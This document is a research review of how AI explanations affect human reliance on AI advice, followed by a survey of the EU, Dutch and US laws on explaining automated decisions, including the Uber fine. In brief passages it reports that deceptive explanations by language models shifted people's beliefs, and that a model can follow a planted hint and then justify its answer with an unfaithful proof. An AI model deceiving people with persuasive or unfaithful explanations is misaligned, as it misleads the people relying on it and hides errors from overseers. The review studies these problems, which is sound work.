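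People may have taken a muddled, unhelpful trace as a crude warning that the answer might be wrong. When they called a trace helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and judged 56 percent correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 36 percent and judged 67 percent correctly. With summaries, people judged 57 percent of answers correctly when they called the summary helpful and 58 percent when they didn't, perhaps because a summary leaves out the false starts. These subgroups are small, but the possibility that summaries remove a useful warning matters because most users see summaries.

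### Arguments for and against

In one of the paper's examples, R1 answers a calculus problem correctly. DeepSeek V3's case for the answer sets out a method that produces it. Its case against lists mistakes a solver could have made, such as forgetting to divide by two, but shows none in R1's solution. A careful reader could take the lack of a definite objection as a good sign. If the answer were wrong, the case against might identify the mistake, provided DeepSeek V3 could find it.

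People who read objections to every answer may also reject more of the right ones. They accepted 67.7 percent of right answers when they read both sides, compared with 74.0 percent when they read the one-sided argument. That difference was not significant, but if it is real, the better format depends on how often the AI is right. Arguing both sides lowered the share of correct judgements by 6.3 percentage points on right answers and raised it by 11.1 points on wrong ones, so the two formats would do equally well with an AI that was right 64 percent of the time. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90 percent of the time, they would judge 71 percent of answers correctly with one-sided arguments and 66 percent with both sides. A bank with a very accurate model might then choose the one-sided format, which would lead its officers to accept more of the model's errors.

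### Screening proposals for MIT Solve

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested written explanations in a real selection process at MIT Solve, which funds social ventures, rather than on exam problems with known answers and only a small bonus at stake. In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 health equity proposals should go forward. Some worked without AI. Others saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject the proposal, either alone or with a written rationale. A panel of experts also assessed the proposals in depth, so an AI mistake here means a disagreement with the panel.

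The main finding has changed between versions of the paper. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reported that evaluators did better with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the recommendations came with rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes what appears to be the latest version, which reports that only the bare recommendations improved decisions. In both versions, adding rationales made evaluators follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions. Rationales particularly increased agreement with advice to reject, so evaluators turned down more proposals that the panel would have kept.

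Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gave figures for this in an interview, ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. When the AI wrongly advised rejecting a good proposal, evaluators overruled it about 80 percent of the time if they saw only the recommendation and about 40 percent if they also saw a rationale. These are round numbers for one kind of mistake, and the rationales may have helped with others. But a proposal that fails the first screening usually gets no second look, so nobody would later discover the mistake.

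*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that rationales made no difference when the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds. When the grounds were subjective, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. Experts and non-experts responded alike. Evaluators who clicked more while examining an objective ground for rejection were more likely to overrule the AI, especially when they had a rationale.

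A likely reason is that evaluators could check objective grounds against the application. An evaluator who reads that a proposal names no partner clinic can search for one, but she has only her own judgement to compare with a well-written paragraph on why the idea isn't original enough. The clicks fit this explanation, though people who already doubted the AI may have clicked more.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were. People relied on the AI somewhat more when they saw an explanation, but their decisions were about as accurate as when they saw only its predictions, however persuasive the explanation was. There were early signs that more persuasive explanations made decisions worse.

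Language models can show the same gap between confidence and accuracy when they take the place of human readers. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o had to predict which of four bands a value would fall into. Their average confidence rating was 3.9 with SHAP scores, performance figures and a written explanation, and 3.3 with none of these. Their accuracy was 39 percent with them and 36 percent without, and the differences in accuracy were not significant. This is a reason not to let language models decide which explanations are useful, though it isn't evidence about people.

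### Verbal logic and visual puzzles

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result in favour of written explanations. The researchers gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the US law-school admission test, chosen so that ChatGPT-5 got six right and four wrong. Every student saw ChatGPT-5's answers. One group also saw its explanations, a second saw explanations by a human expert, a third saw the probability that the model gave to each option, and the fourth saw only the answers.

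| What students saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

"Corrected" means the student rejected the AI's answer and chose the right option, which is harder than only rejecting it. ChatGPT-5's explanations raised accuracy by 24 points, about 16 from students accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. In most experiments where explanations raise accuracy, the gain comes only from people accepting more right answers. The students given ChatGPT-5's explanations were also the only group that did better than the AI, which scored 60 percent.

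The experiment was small, with 20 students in each group. Each group judged 80 wrong answers in total. The group that saw ChatGPT-5's explanations corrected 38 of them, and the group that saw only the answers corrected 22. The paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrections, which suggests a copying error, so it is unclear how certain the gain in corrections is. The accuracy gain is large enough to take seriously, but even the best group corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes.

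The expert explanations came from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where they didn't significantly help people with law-school questions. In the later study, students scored 17 points higher with ChatGPT-5's explanations than with the expert ones. The earlier result may therefore be partly due to the explanations Bansal's team used.

Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a grid of shapes. In one study, 27 students gave an answer, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw either a written explanation or a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8 percent after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after they saw the AI's answer (from 3.66 to 3.61 out of 5), but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

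A second study compared five groups of 20 students. They solved 24.6 percent of the puzzles without AI and between 53.5 and 60.5 percent with AI advice, with no significant differences between the forms of advice. Students who read written explanations corrected 16.2 percent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 37.5 percent for students who saw probabilities, but the overall test of these differences narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055).

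Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations in words suit verbal tasks better than visual ones, because a student who reads about shapes has to turn the words back into a picture. They add that their experiments can't confirm this, since the puzzles and the law-school questions differed in other ways too. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained the puzzles, while the newer ChatGPT-5 explained the law-school questions and may simply have explained them better.

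### What a reader can check

Still, the form of the task probably matters. For example, a model might write, "Every manager came to the meeting. Ruth came to the meeting. So Ruth is a manager." A reader can see that the conclusion doesn't follow, because other people might have come too. She can tell this from the text alone, without knowing how the model reached its answer or even that a model wrote the argument.

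Suppose the explanation of a visual puzzle states that the triangle turns by 45 degrees in each row. To check this, the reader has to find the triangle in each row and remember its angle while looking at the next. The explanation reads just as smoothly if the model has misread the picture. A claim about the model's hidden computation, such as "I gave the most weight to debt", is even harder to check, because the page has nothing to compare it with. Only someone who can run the model on altered inputs can test it.

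An argument can therefore justify trust in an answer without being faithful to how the model reached it. If a model picked the answer because of a planted hint and then wrote a valid proof, the answer is still right. But an engineer can't learn about the hint from the proof, and the model may follow the next hint to a wrong answer. A faithful trace may record how the model went wrong, but this helps only readers who can spot the mistake.

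Even when an explanation is in words, the reader has to be able to follow its steps. Like Cohen's students, the participants in Palod's experiment read arguments, but these were about calculus and physics that most of them couldn't do. Cohen's students worked on problems that a careful person can solve without special knowledge.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. They recommend teaching people to recognise logically invalid arguments. This training would protect readers from the argument about Ruth, but not from a valid argument that starts from a false premise.

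People need information from outside the explanation to check facts. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

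Cited sources and contradictions can both help a loan officer spot errors in a model's account of its answer. He can confirm how much an applicant owes from her file, but not that most people with that much debt default. If the model cites the bank's own records for that claim, someone can look it up. If it puts her debt at 3,000 euros in one paragraph and 5,000 in another, he knows to open the file, even though he can't see how the model works. But if he sees only a summary, it may mention just one of the figures, and he would miss the contradiction.

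## Why do explanations raise trust in wrong answers, and what prevents it?

A loan officer who could catch an AI's mistake by opening the applicant's file may not open it, because checking takes time and usually turns up nothing. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat this as a choice in which people weigh the effort of doing the task themselves or checking the AI's answer against the risk of accepting the answer as it stands. If that is right, an explanation reduces overreliance only when it makes checking much easier.

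### When checking pays

A check is worth the effort when

(chance that the AI is wrong) × (loss from a wrong decision) × (chance that the check catches the error) > cost of checking

Suppose the AI gives wrong advice on 10 percent of files, a wrong decision creates 50 minutes of extra work for the officer, and a check catches 60 percent of errors. A check then saves him 0.10 × 50 × 0.60 = 3 minutes on average. If the check takes 5 minutes, he is better off accepting the advice without it. An explanation that shows which figure to look up might cut the checking time to 2 minutes, which makes checking worthwhile.

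But he decides whether to check based on how often he thinks the AI is wrong. If the explanation also convinces him that the AI is wrong only 4 percent of the time, a check seems to save 1.2 minutes, less than the 2 minutes it takes, so he stops checking, even though the AI makes as many mistakes as before. With these numbers, the explanation is useful only as long as he believes that at least one answer in 15 is wrong. The explanation can also fail by making wrong answers look right. If he would then catch only 30 percent of errors by checking, a check saves 1.5 minutes, and again he is better off skipping it.

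This calculation includes only the officer's own loss, so a choice that is sensible for him can be bad for the applicant. If a wrong refusal harms her as much as losing 500 minutes would, checking her file is worth 12 minutes to her even at an error rate of 4 percent.

### Mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully would find the mistake.

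In the first experiment, the drawn path made no clear difference in small mazes, where people could easily find the exit themselves, or in medium-sized mazes, where the researchers had expected it to help. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall.

The researchers then made the explanation harder to check by writing the path out in words ("left, up, right" and so on). People accepted more wrong answers with the written path than with the drawn one, and about as many as with no explanation. In another version, the drawn path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version, with three wrong answers each. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

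These results support the cost-benefit account, but the mazes were a favourable test for explanations because every wrong answer came with visible proof of the error, a path that crossed a wall. When a loan model wrongly predicts a default and lists "high debt" as the reason, nothing on the screen shows that the prediction is wrong. The researchers also tried to keep trust from affecting the results by calling the AI's answers "suggestions", never stating its accuracy, and letting people see it make mistakes in practice rounds. The experiments therefore show what happens when an explanation makes checking easier, but they provide little evidence about what happens when it also makes people think errors are rarer.

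### Answers that people can verify

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help a person and an AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's answer. They compare this with mathematical problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Solving a maze, for example, may require trying every branch, but someone shown a path can check it just by following it.

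They list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In all five where they judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people with the AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 others, they judge that the explanation did not allow verification, and people with the AI did not do better than both. In the remaining three, people with the AI did better than both, but the explanation may have added nothing, because the AI's answer and confidence had the same effect without it.

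Highlighting the text behind an AI's answer can help readers check it on some tasks but not others. If someone asks where Einstein was born and the AI highlights the sentence in a reliable encyclopedia that says Ulm, the reader can verify the answer at once. Highlighted praise in a film review doesn't show that the review is positive, because the reviewer may still conclude that the film is bad. In Bansal's review tasks, such highlighting rarely helped.

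The maze results fit the argument only if verifiability is a matter of degree, as Fok and Weld allow. People could verify the drawn path in the medium-sized mazes and the written path in the large ones, but neither reduced overreliance, probably because they saved too little effort.

Results on law-school questions are harder to reconcile with this theory. Fok and Weld classify written arguments about such questions as not verifiable, but the students tested by Cohen and colleagues corrected more of the AI's errors on them when they read ChatGPT-5's explanations. Perhaps those explanations were easier to verify than the ones in the earlier experiment. But if researchers decide whether an explanation was verifiable after they know whether it helped, no result could disprove the theory. A better test would first measure how quickly people catch planted errors when given an explanation, then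 use that to predict whether the explanation will improve their decisions.

Fok and Weld offer one such prediction. Suppose an AI recommends one of a maze's three exits as the nearest. They expect that drawing the shortest path to that exit won't help people much, because the other two might be nearer, but drawing the shortest path to each of the three will.

A loan officer can't fully verify an AI's advice, because whether a borrower repays depends partly on events that nobody can foresee. Two applicants may have identical files and get identical advice, and then one repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, an officer who followed the advice both times relied on it appropriately once and overrelied on it once. Fok and Weld propose judging his strategy instead, by whether he follows the AI when it can be expected to do better than he would. By that standard, skipping a check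 that isn't worth the effort isn't a mistake, even if an error gets through. But he can apply the standard only if he has a realistic idea of how often the AI is wrong, and a reassuring explanation can distort that idea.

### Explanations that reassure

"The model refused this application because it found a high risk of default" looks like an explanation but adds nothing to the refusal. Fok and Weld cite research in which explanations raised trust regardless of their quality. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest this happens because studying every explanation takes effort, so people instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, which any explanation improves. If so, an empty explanation would make a loan officer less inclined to check each file, including those where the AI is wrong.

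The maze experiments are some evidence against this, since people who got the tedious written path accepted no more wrong answers than people who got no explanation. But the researchers designed those experiments to keep trust from affecting the results.

An explanation can also make people believe they understand a model in more detail than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. A loan officer looking at a bar chart of five features may feel he knows how the model works but be unable to predict its answer on the next application.

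*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) attributes the results of a loan experiment to this illusion. In the experiment, 306 people judged ten loan applications with an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Everyone decided first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. One group got no explanation. A second had a dashboard with five explanation tools, including SHAP and counterfactuals. The rest used the same tools through a chatbot, which either followed a script or used the language model GPT-4. One scripted version also asked people to compare their reasons with the loan AI's.

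| | Switched when only the AI was right | Kept their answer when only they were right | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted chatbot | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Scripted chatbot that compared reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

When people had answered correctly and then saw wrong advice, they kept their answer 57 percent of the time without an explanation, but only 11 percent of the time with the GPT-4 chatbot. Every form of explanation made people significantly more likely to abandon a right answer, though overall accuracy did not differ significantly. The chatbots also made decisions take at least twice as long, so they are a poor remedy for overreliance. They gave people more information about the model but no way to check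 whether an applicant would repay.

The evidence for the illusion itself is weaker. To measure understanding, He and colleagues asked people which three features had most influenced their own decisions, then compared the answers with the model's SHAP ranking. The match was worst in the GPT-4 group. But someone can understand a model and still weigh the features differently. The paper's abstract also reports that the chatbot improved understanding and trust compared with the dashboard, although neither difference was significant.

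### Judging one's own ability

Whether people check or override an AI also depends on how good they think they are at the task. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations change this. They asked 149 German estate agents to predict the listing prices of four apartments and counted a prediction as right if it was within 10 percent of the true price. For each apartment, the agents could predict the price themselves or leave it to an AI, without seeing the AI's prediction.

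Before the agents started, a randomly chosen group of them saw SHAP charts of how the AI generally used features such as living space and year of construction. All the agents then estimated how often their own predictions would be right. Those who had not seen the charts expected to be right 54.2 percent of the time and were right 10.8 percent of the time. Those who had seen them expected to be right 43.7 percent of the time and were right 14.4 percent of the time. The charts reduced overconfidence from about 43 percentage points to 29. About three-quarters of the reduction came from lower expectations. The rest came from slightly better predictions, but that improvement was not significant. The charts also did not significantly change how accurate the agents thought the AI was.

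Agents who had seen the charts handed more predictions to the AI and were better at choosing which ones to hand over. In a second experiment, 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay. The effect occurred mainly when the AI's reasoning differed from the person's own. For example, a loan officer may learn that the model gives great weight to whether an applicant is a new customer, which he had thought unimportant. He may then doubt his own judgement of new customers and leave those cases to the model.

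That is an improvement if the model is right about new customers. If it has only picked up an accident in the data, such as the branch code that marked defaulters, the officer will wrongly doubt his own judgement instead of the model's. The summary of an earlier version of *Knowing (Not) to Know* also warns that explanations may lower people's confidence even when those people perform well. The participants chose whether to hand a case to the AI before seeing its answer, so the experiments don't show that humbler people are better at spotting a wrong answer once they see it.

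### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people think less when they see an explanation, a designer can make them think before they accept the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this, called cognitive forcing functions. One made people decide before they saw the advice, then let them revise their decision. Another showed the advice only if they clicked a button, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient in 75 percent of cases.

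| | No AI | Advice with explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong ingredient advice followed | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that the designs lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right. They are worth using where accepting a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one. Results did not differ significantly between the three designs, so the experiment gives no evidence that deciding first works better than waiting half a minute.

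People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple explanations (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but these differences were not significant. The paper's claim that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most rests largely on correlations. People who liked and trusted their version more did worse when the AI was wrong. The cause could run the other way, since someone who distrusts an AI has more reason to check it. Even so, a company that picks the design users say they prefer may well get more overreliance.

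The benefit also depended partly on whether people enjoy effortful thinking. Only those who do caught significantly more of the AI's errors on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. Both groups gained about equally at finding the ingredient.

The loan experiment suggests that this remedy isn't enough on its own. Everyone in it had decided before seeing the advice, and explanations still led many of them to abandon right answers. Answering first gives people something to compare with the AI's answer, but doesn't help them judge which is better.

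### Showing uncertainty and stating limits

A confidence figure could show the officer which files to check. In Bansal's beer-review task, the AI's error rate was 28 percent on the 25 reviews it was least confident about and 4 percent on the other 25. With the same error rates, a check would save the loan officer an average of 8.4 minutes on each doubtful file and 1.2 minutes on each of the others. He should check the doubtful files even if each check takes 5 minutes and he has no explanation.

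Displaying the AI's confidence works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong and people act on the figure. Buçinca and colleagues tested a version that showed the AI's confidence alongside the explanation whenever the AI was unsure, but the results did not differ significantly from those for the explanation alone. The advantage of probabilities over written explanations on Cohen's visual puzzles may be due to chance. Uncertainty is easy to display, and the calculation suggests it should help, but there is little direct evidence that it reduces overreliance.

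General warnings about a model have done little so far. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency map. Beforehand, one group saw no examples, one saw cases where the AI was confident, one saw cases where it was unsure, and one saw one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's answer for the same lesion.

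The researchers compared people's ratings with the AI's actual accuracy. The warning had a small, inconsistent effect on how closely ratings of single cases matched that accuracy, and only compared with the group that saw no examples. Once the researchers allowed for differences between participants, the warning had no significant effect on trust in the system as a whole. It didn't matter whether the examples made the AI look good or bad.

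Participants' ratings of trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy were strongly correlated (0.87 to 0.93), so the questions may have missed finer differences. Participants also made no decisions, so the warning might still affect what people decide. But a sentence on the login screen about the model's limits is unlikely to tell a loan officer which of his sixty files to open. A warning on a particular file, such as "the model has seen few applicants like this one", would be closer to what he needs.

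### Evidence without a recommendation

A more radical remedy is to withhold the answer that people might accept without thinking. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that AI should give evidence for and against each option and leave the decision to the person, an approach known as evaluative AI. The officer would see that the applicant's steady income favours approval and her missed payment counts against it, but the model would not recommend a decision.

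The chatbot that compared people's reasons with the model's was based on Miller's proposal. He and colleagues found no significant difference in trust or appropriate reliance between it and the ordinary scripted chatbot. This did not fully test the proposal, because people still saw the AI's recommendation. In Palod's experiment, written arguments for and against an answer misled people less than one-sided arguments did, but people saw the answer there too.

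Without a recommendation, people can't save effort by accepting the AI's answer. This prevents one kind of overreliance, but they also have to think through every case, including those where the AI would have been right. If this adds 5 minutes to each of the officer's sixty files, he spends five more hours on them. The AI's choice of evidence could also still mislead people. Withholding the recommendation makes most sense for rare and serious decisions, where the extra time matters less, but it needs to be tested in a trial that actually does so.

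### Feedback

People can find out how often an AI is wrong, instead of relying on an impression, if they learn the right answer after each case. But Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies and found that only ten included feedback on the right answers. A typical study had 30 cases, no practice and no feedback.

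The researchers compared people working with an AI against the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. With explanations but no feedback, the pair did worse by 0.31 standard deviations (95 percent credible interval 0.11 to 0.48). With explanations and feedback, the pair did better by 0.30, though the interval includes zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Feedback made no detectable difference in studies without explanations. These results suggest that people can learn from experience which explanations to believe.

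The evidence for feedback is promising but indirect. Only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback. None of the 74 studies tested feedback by giving it to only some participants, so participants in the studies with feedback may have done better for other reasons. For instance, feedback is easiest to give on tasks with clear answers, and an AI's answers may also be easier to check on those tasks. Berger and colleagues checked other characteristics of the studies and found that the direction of the effect stayed the same, but they call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

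Other results fit the idea. In the maze experiments, people practised with the AI and learned after each practice maze whether they had been right. In Bansal's book-review task, where highlighting did help people with the AI's errors, they learned the correct answer after every review. Ventura's participants never learned the true diagnoses, and they did not get better at judging the AI over the 15 cases.

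Feedback helps most when it is quick and accurate. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaulted, and by then he will have forgotten the explanation. A bank could train him on old applications. It would show him the model's advice and explanation, ask for his decision, and then tell him whether the borrower defaulted. After a few hundred files, he might learn that the model overestimates the risk of lending to people who have recently changed jobs. But he would learn only about the kinds of applicant the bank had approved.

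## What must people affected by a decision be told, and does it help them?

An applicant who is refused a loan sees only the model's decision on her own application, so she can't learn from experience when to doubt the model. She depends on what the bank tells her, and the bank has little reason to help her complain. Many countries therefore require the bank by law to give her some information. This helps her only if she can use it to find a mistake or to get the loan next time.

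### Two articles of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if it needs them for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences for them.

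Neither article mentions an explanation. The word appears only in Recital 71, in the regulation's non-binding preamble, and lawyers argued for years about whether a right to an explanation existed. Both articles also concern decisions in which no person played a real part, so a bank that has a loan officer sign every refusal can argue that they don't apply to its refusals.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use to decide on loans (C-634/21). The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could say that it had decided nothing, and the bank could say that it didn't know how the score was calculated. After the ruling, a loan officer's signature isn't enough to take a case outside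 Article 22 if the officer nearly always follows the score.

A second case, about an Austrian mobile phone customer, concerned what the agency then has to tell people. A phone company refused her a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was actually good. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet broke the law by giving her neither meaningful information about the logic of the check nor a sufficient reason for withholding it. The court that had to enforce this ruling didn't know what the company should hand over, so it asked the Court of Justice.

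The Court ruled in February 2025 that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

The invented loan model shows what is wrong with handing over a formula. This one reproduces all eight of its predictions:

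risk = 10 + 4I + 8D + 6M + 8ID + 4IDM

I, D and M are 1 if the applicant has a low income, high debt or a missed payment, respectively, and 0 if she doesn't. If the bank sent her this full description of the model, she would still learn very little about her refusal, because she wouldn't know that the bank had entered a 1 for debt, or that it did so because of a loan she has already repaid. If the bank instead told her "We recorded high debt, based on a car loan of 9,000 euros", she could see the mistake at once without learning how the model works.

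The words "actually applied" in effect make faithfulness a legal requirement. If the applicant's postcode caused the refusal, a letter that gives a short credit history as the reason breaks the rule, even if that reason sounds sensible. The applicant cannot tell that the reason is wrong, so the rule protects her only if someone with access to the model checks it.

### Trade secrets

Companies often refuse to explain a score on the grounds that it is a trade secret. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company that wants to do this must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. The ruling also bars national laws that generally deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The case concerned such a provision in Austria, which Datenschutz-Notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit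 scoring* identifies as Section 4(6) of the country's Data Protection Act.

This division of labour is sensible because the applicant rarely needs the secret part, such as the exact weights, to find an error in her own file. An official who sees the weights can check that the description given to the applicant is true, which she could not do herself even if she had them. But the process is slow for someone who wants a phone contract. Courts have moved in the same direction in cases involving other agencies, perhaps because of the ruling. A German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain how it calculated individual scores, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

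### Uber's deactivated drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over automated decisions about its drivers. Only one GDPR fine has been larger. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers 2018 to 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

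Uber's software tracked how people drove and how customers rated them, and it suspended a driver's account if it detected signs of possible fraud. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives two examples of such signs: taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Low ratings also led to suspension and, according to the Dutch regulator, ratings that stayed low led to permanent removal. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that received the original complaint, describes a complete absence of human intervention. A driver whose account was blocked couldn't earn anything through Uber, so the effect was clearly significant.

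The authority found two violations. Uber let software alone make decisions that cost drivers their income, and it did not sufficiently inform drivers of this. A perfect explanation would have fixed only the failure to inform. According to PPC Land, the GDPR does not forbid scoring or deactivating drivers. The law requires a person to review the case, unless an exception applies and the safeguards are in place.

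WageIndicator's *April 2023* summarises a separate civil judgment by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal on what Uber had to tell drivers whose accounts it had closed. The drivers had received a notice that they had broken their contract by committing fraud, but nobody from Uber had spoken to them or heard their side. The court ordered Uber to give them the personal data behind the decision, in a form that would let them check whether the data were accurate and lawfully used. Uber cited trade secrets, but the court did not accept that these justified a complete refusal.

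A driver who is told only "You committed fraud" can do little except deny it. Suppose Uber had told him instead that on 3 May he took a route 6 kilometres longer than the one it expected. He could reply that the police had closed the bridge, without knowing how the fraud model was trained or how it weighs detours against cancelled trips. The language of the information matters as much as its detail. In an earlier case, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023) criticised Uber for giving drivers its guidance notes only in English.

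Uber has appealed against the 2026 fine, and no court has given a final ruling. Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* points out that the two sides disagree about what happened as well as about the law. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one of the five years and leaves out drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud, so it is a poor guide to how many people were affected.

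### Does a human reviewer help?

In the civil case, Uber argued that people were involved because a risk team in Kraków investigated each suspicion of fraud by hand. The court found no evidence that this was much more than a symbolic act. Uber could not identify a single case in which the team had contacted the driver after a first warning and based its decision on that conversation.

The Dutch authority has since proposed a general standard. According to PPC Land, its draft guidance of March 2025 requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software, and to use it when necessary. The experiments on overreliance suggest that giving reviewers this authority is easier than getting them to use it well. In the invented example of 100 loan decisions, the officer who saw the model's advice with explanations was free to reject it, but still accepted 15 of its 20 wrong answers. If he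 reviews complaints the same way, he will uphold three out of four wrong refusals, and the applicants will be told that a person confirmed them. A colleague who looks at the file before seeing the model's advice might do better, though the evidence for this is mixed.

A Dutch survey published in April 2026 found that nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention, PPC Land reports. That right may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. Under the proposal, a company could let software decide alone even if a person could have made the decision.

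### Other laws

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that a company bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness. The person affected can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's articles, it plainly includes cases where a loan officer decides with the model's advice. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right, and it will probably have little effect until the Act's rules on high-risk systems apply.

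American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer, whether a person or a program made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score or that the refusal followed internal policy. Lenders usually list up to four reasons, often from a standard set of codes, such as card balances too high compared with the credit limits.

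For the applicant with all three problems, an American refusal letter might list high debt, low income and a missed payment. She could check each reason against her own records, which makes the letter more useful than a bare refusal, but she wouldn't learn how much debt is too much.

The UK has moved towards allowing more automated decisions. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 companies can justify these decisions by their "legitimate interests", a looser ground than the EU accepts. They must also provide safeguards, such as information about the decisions and a way to contest them before a human reviewer. The firm doubts that the Act makes Uber's old process legal in Britain.

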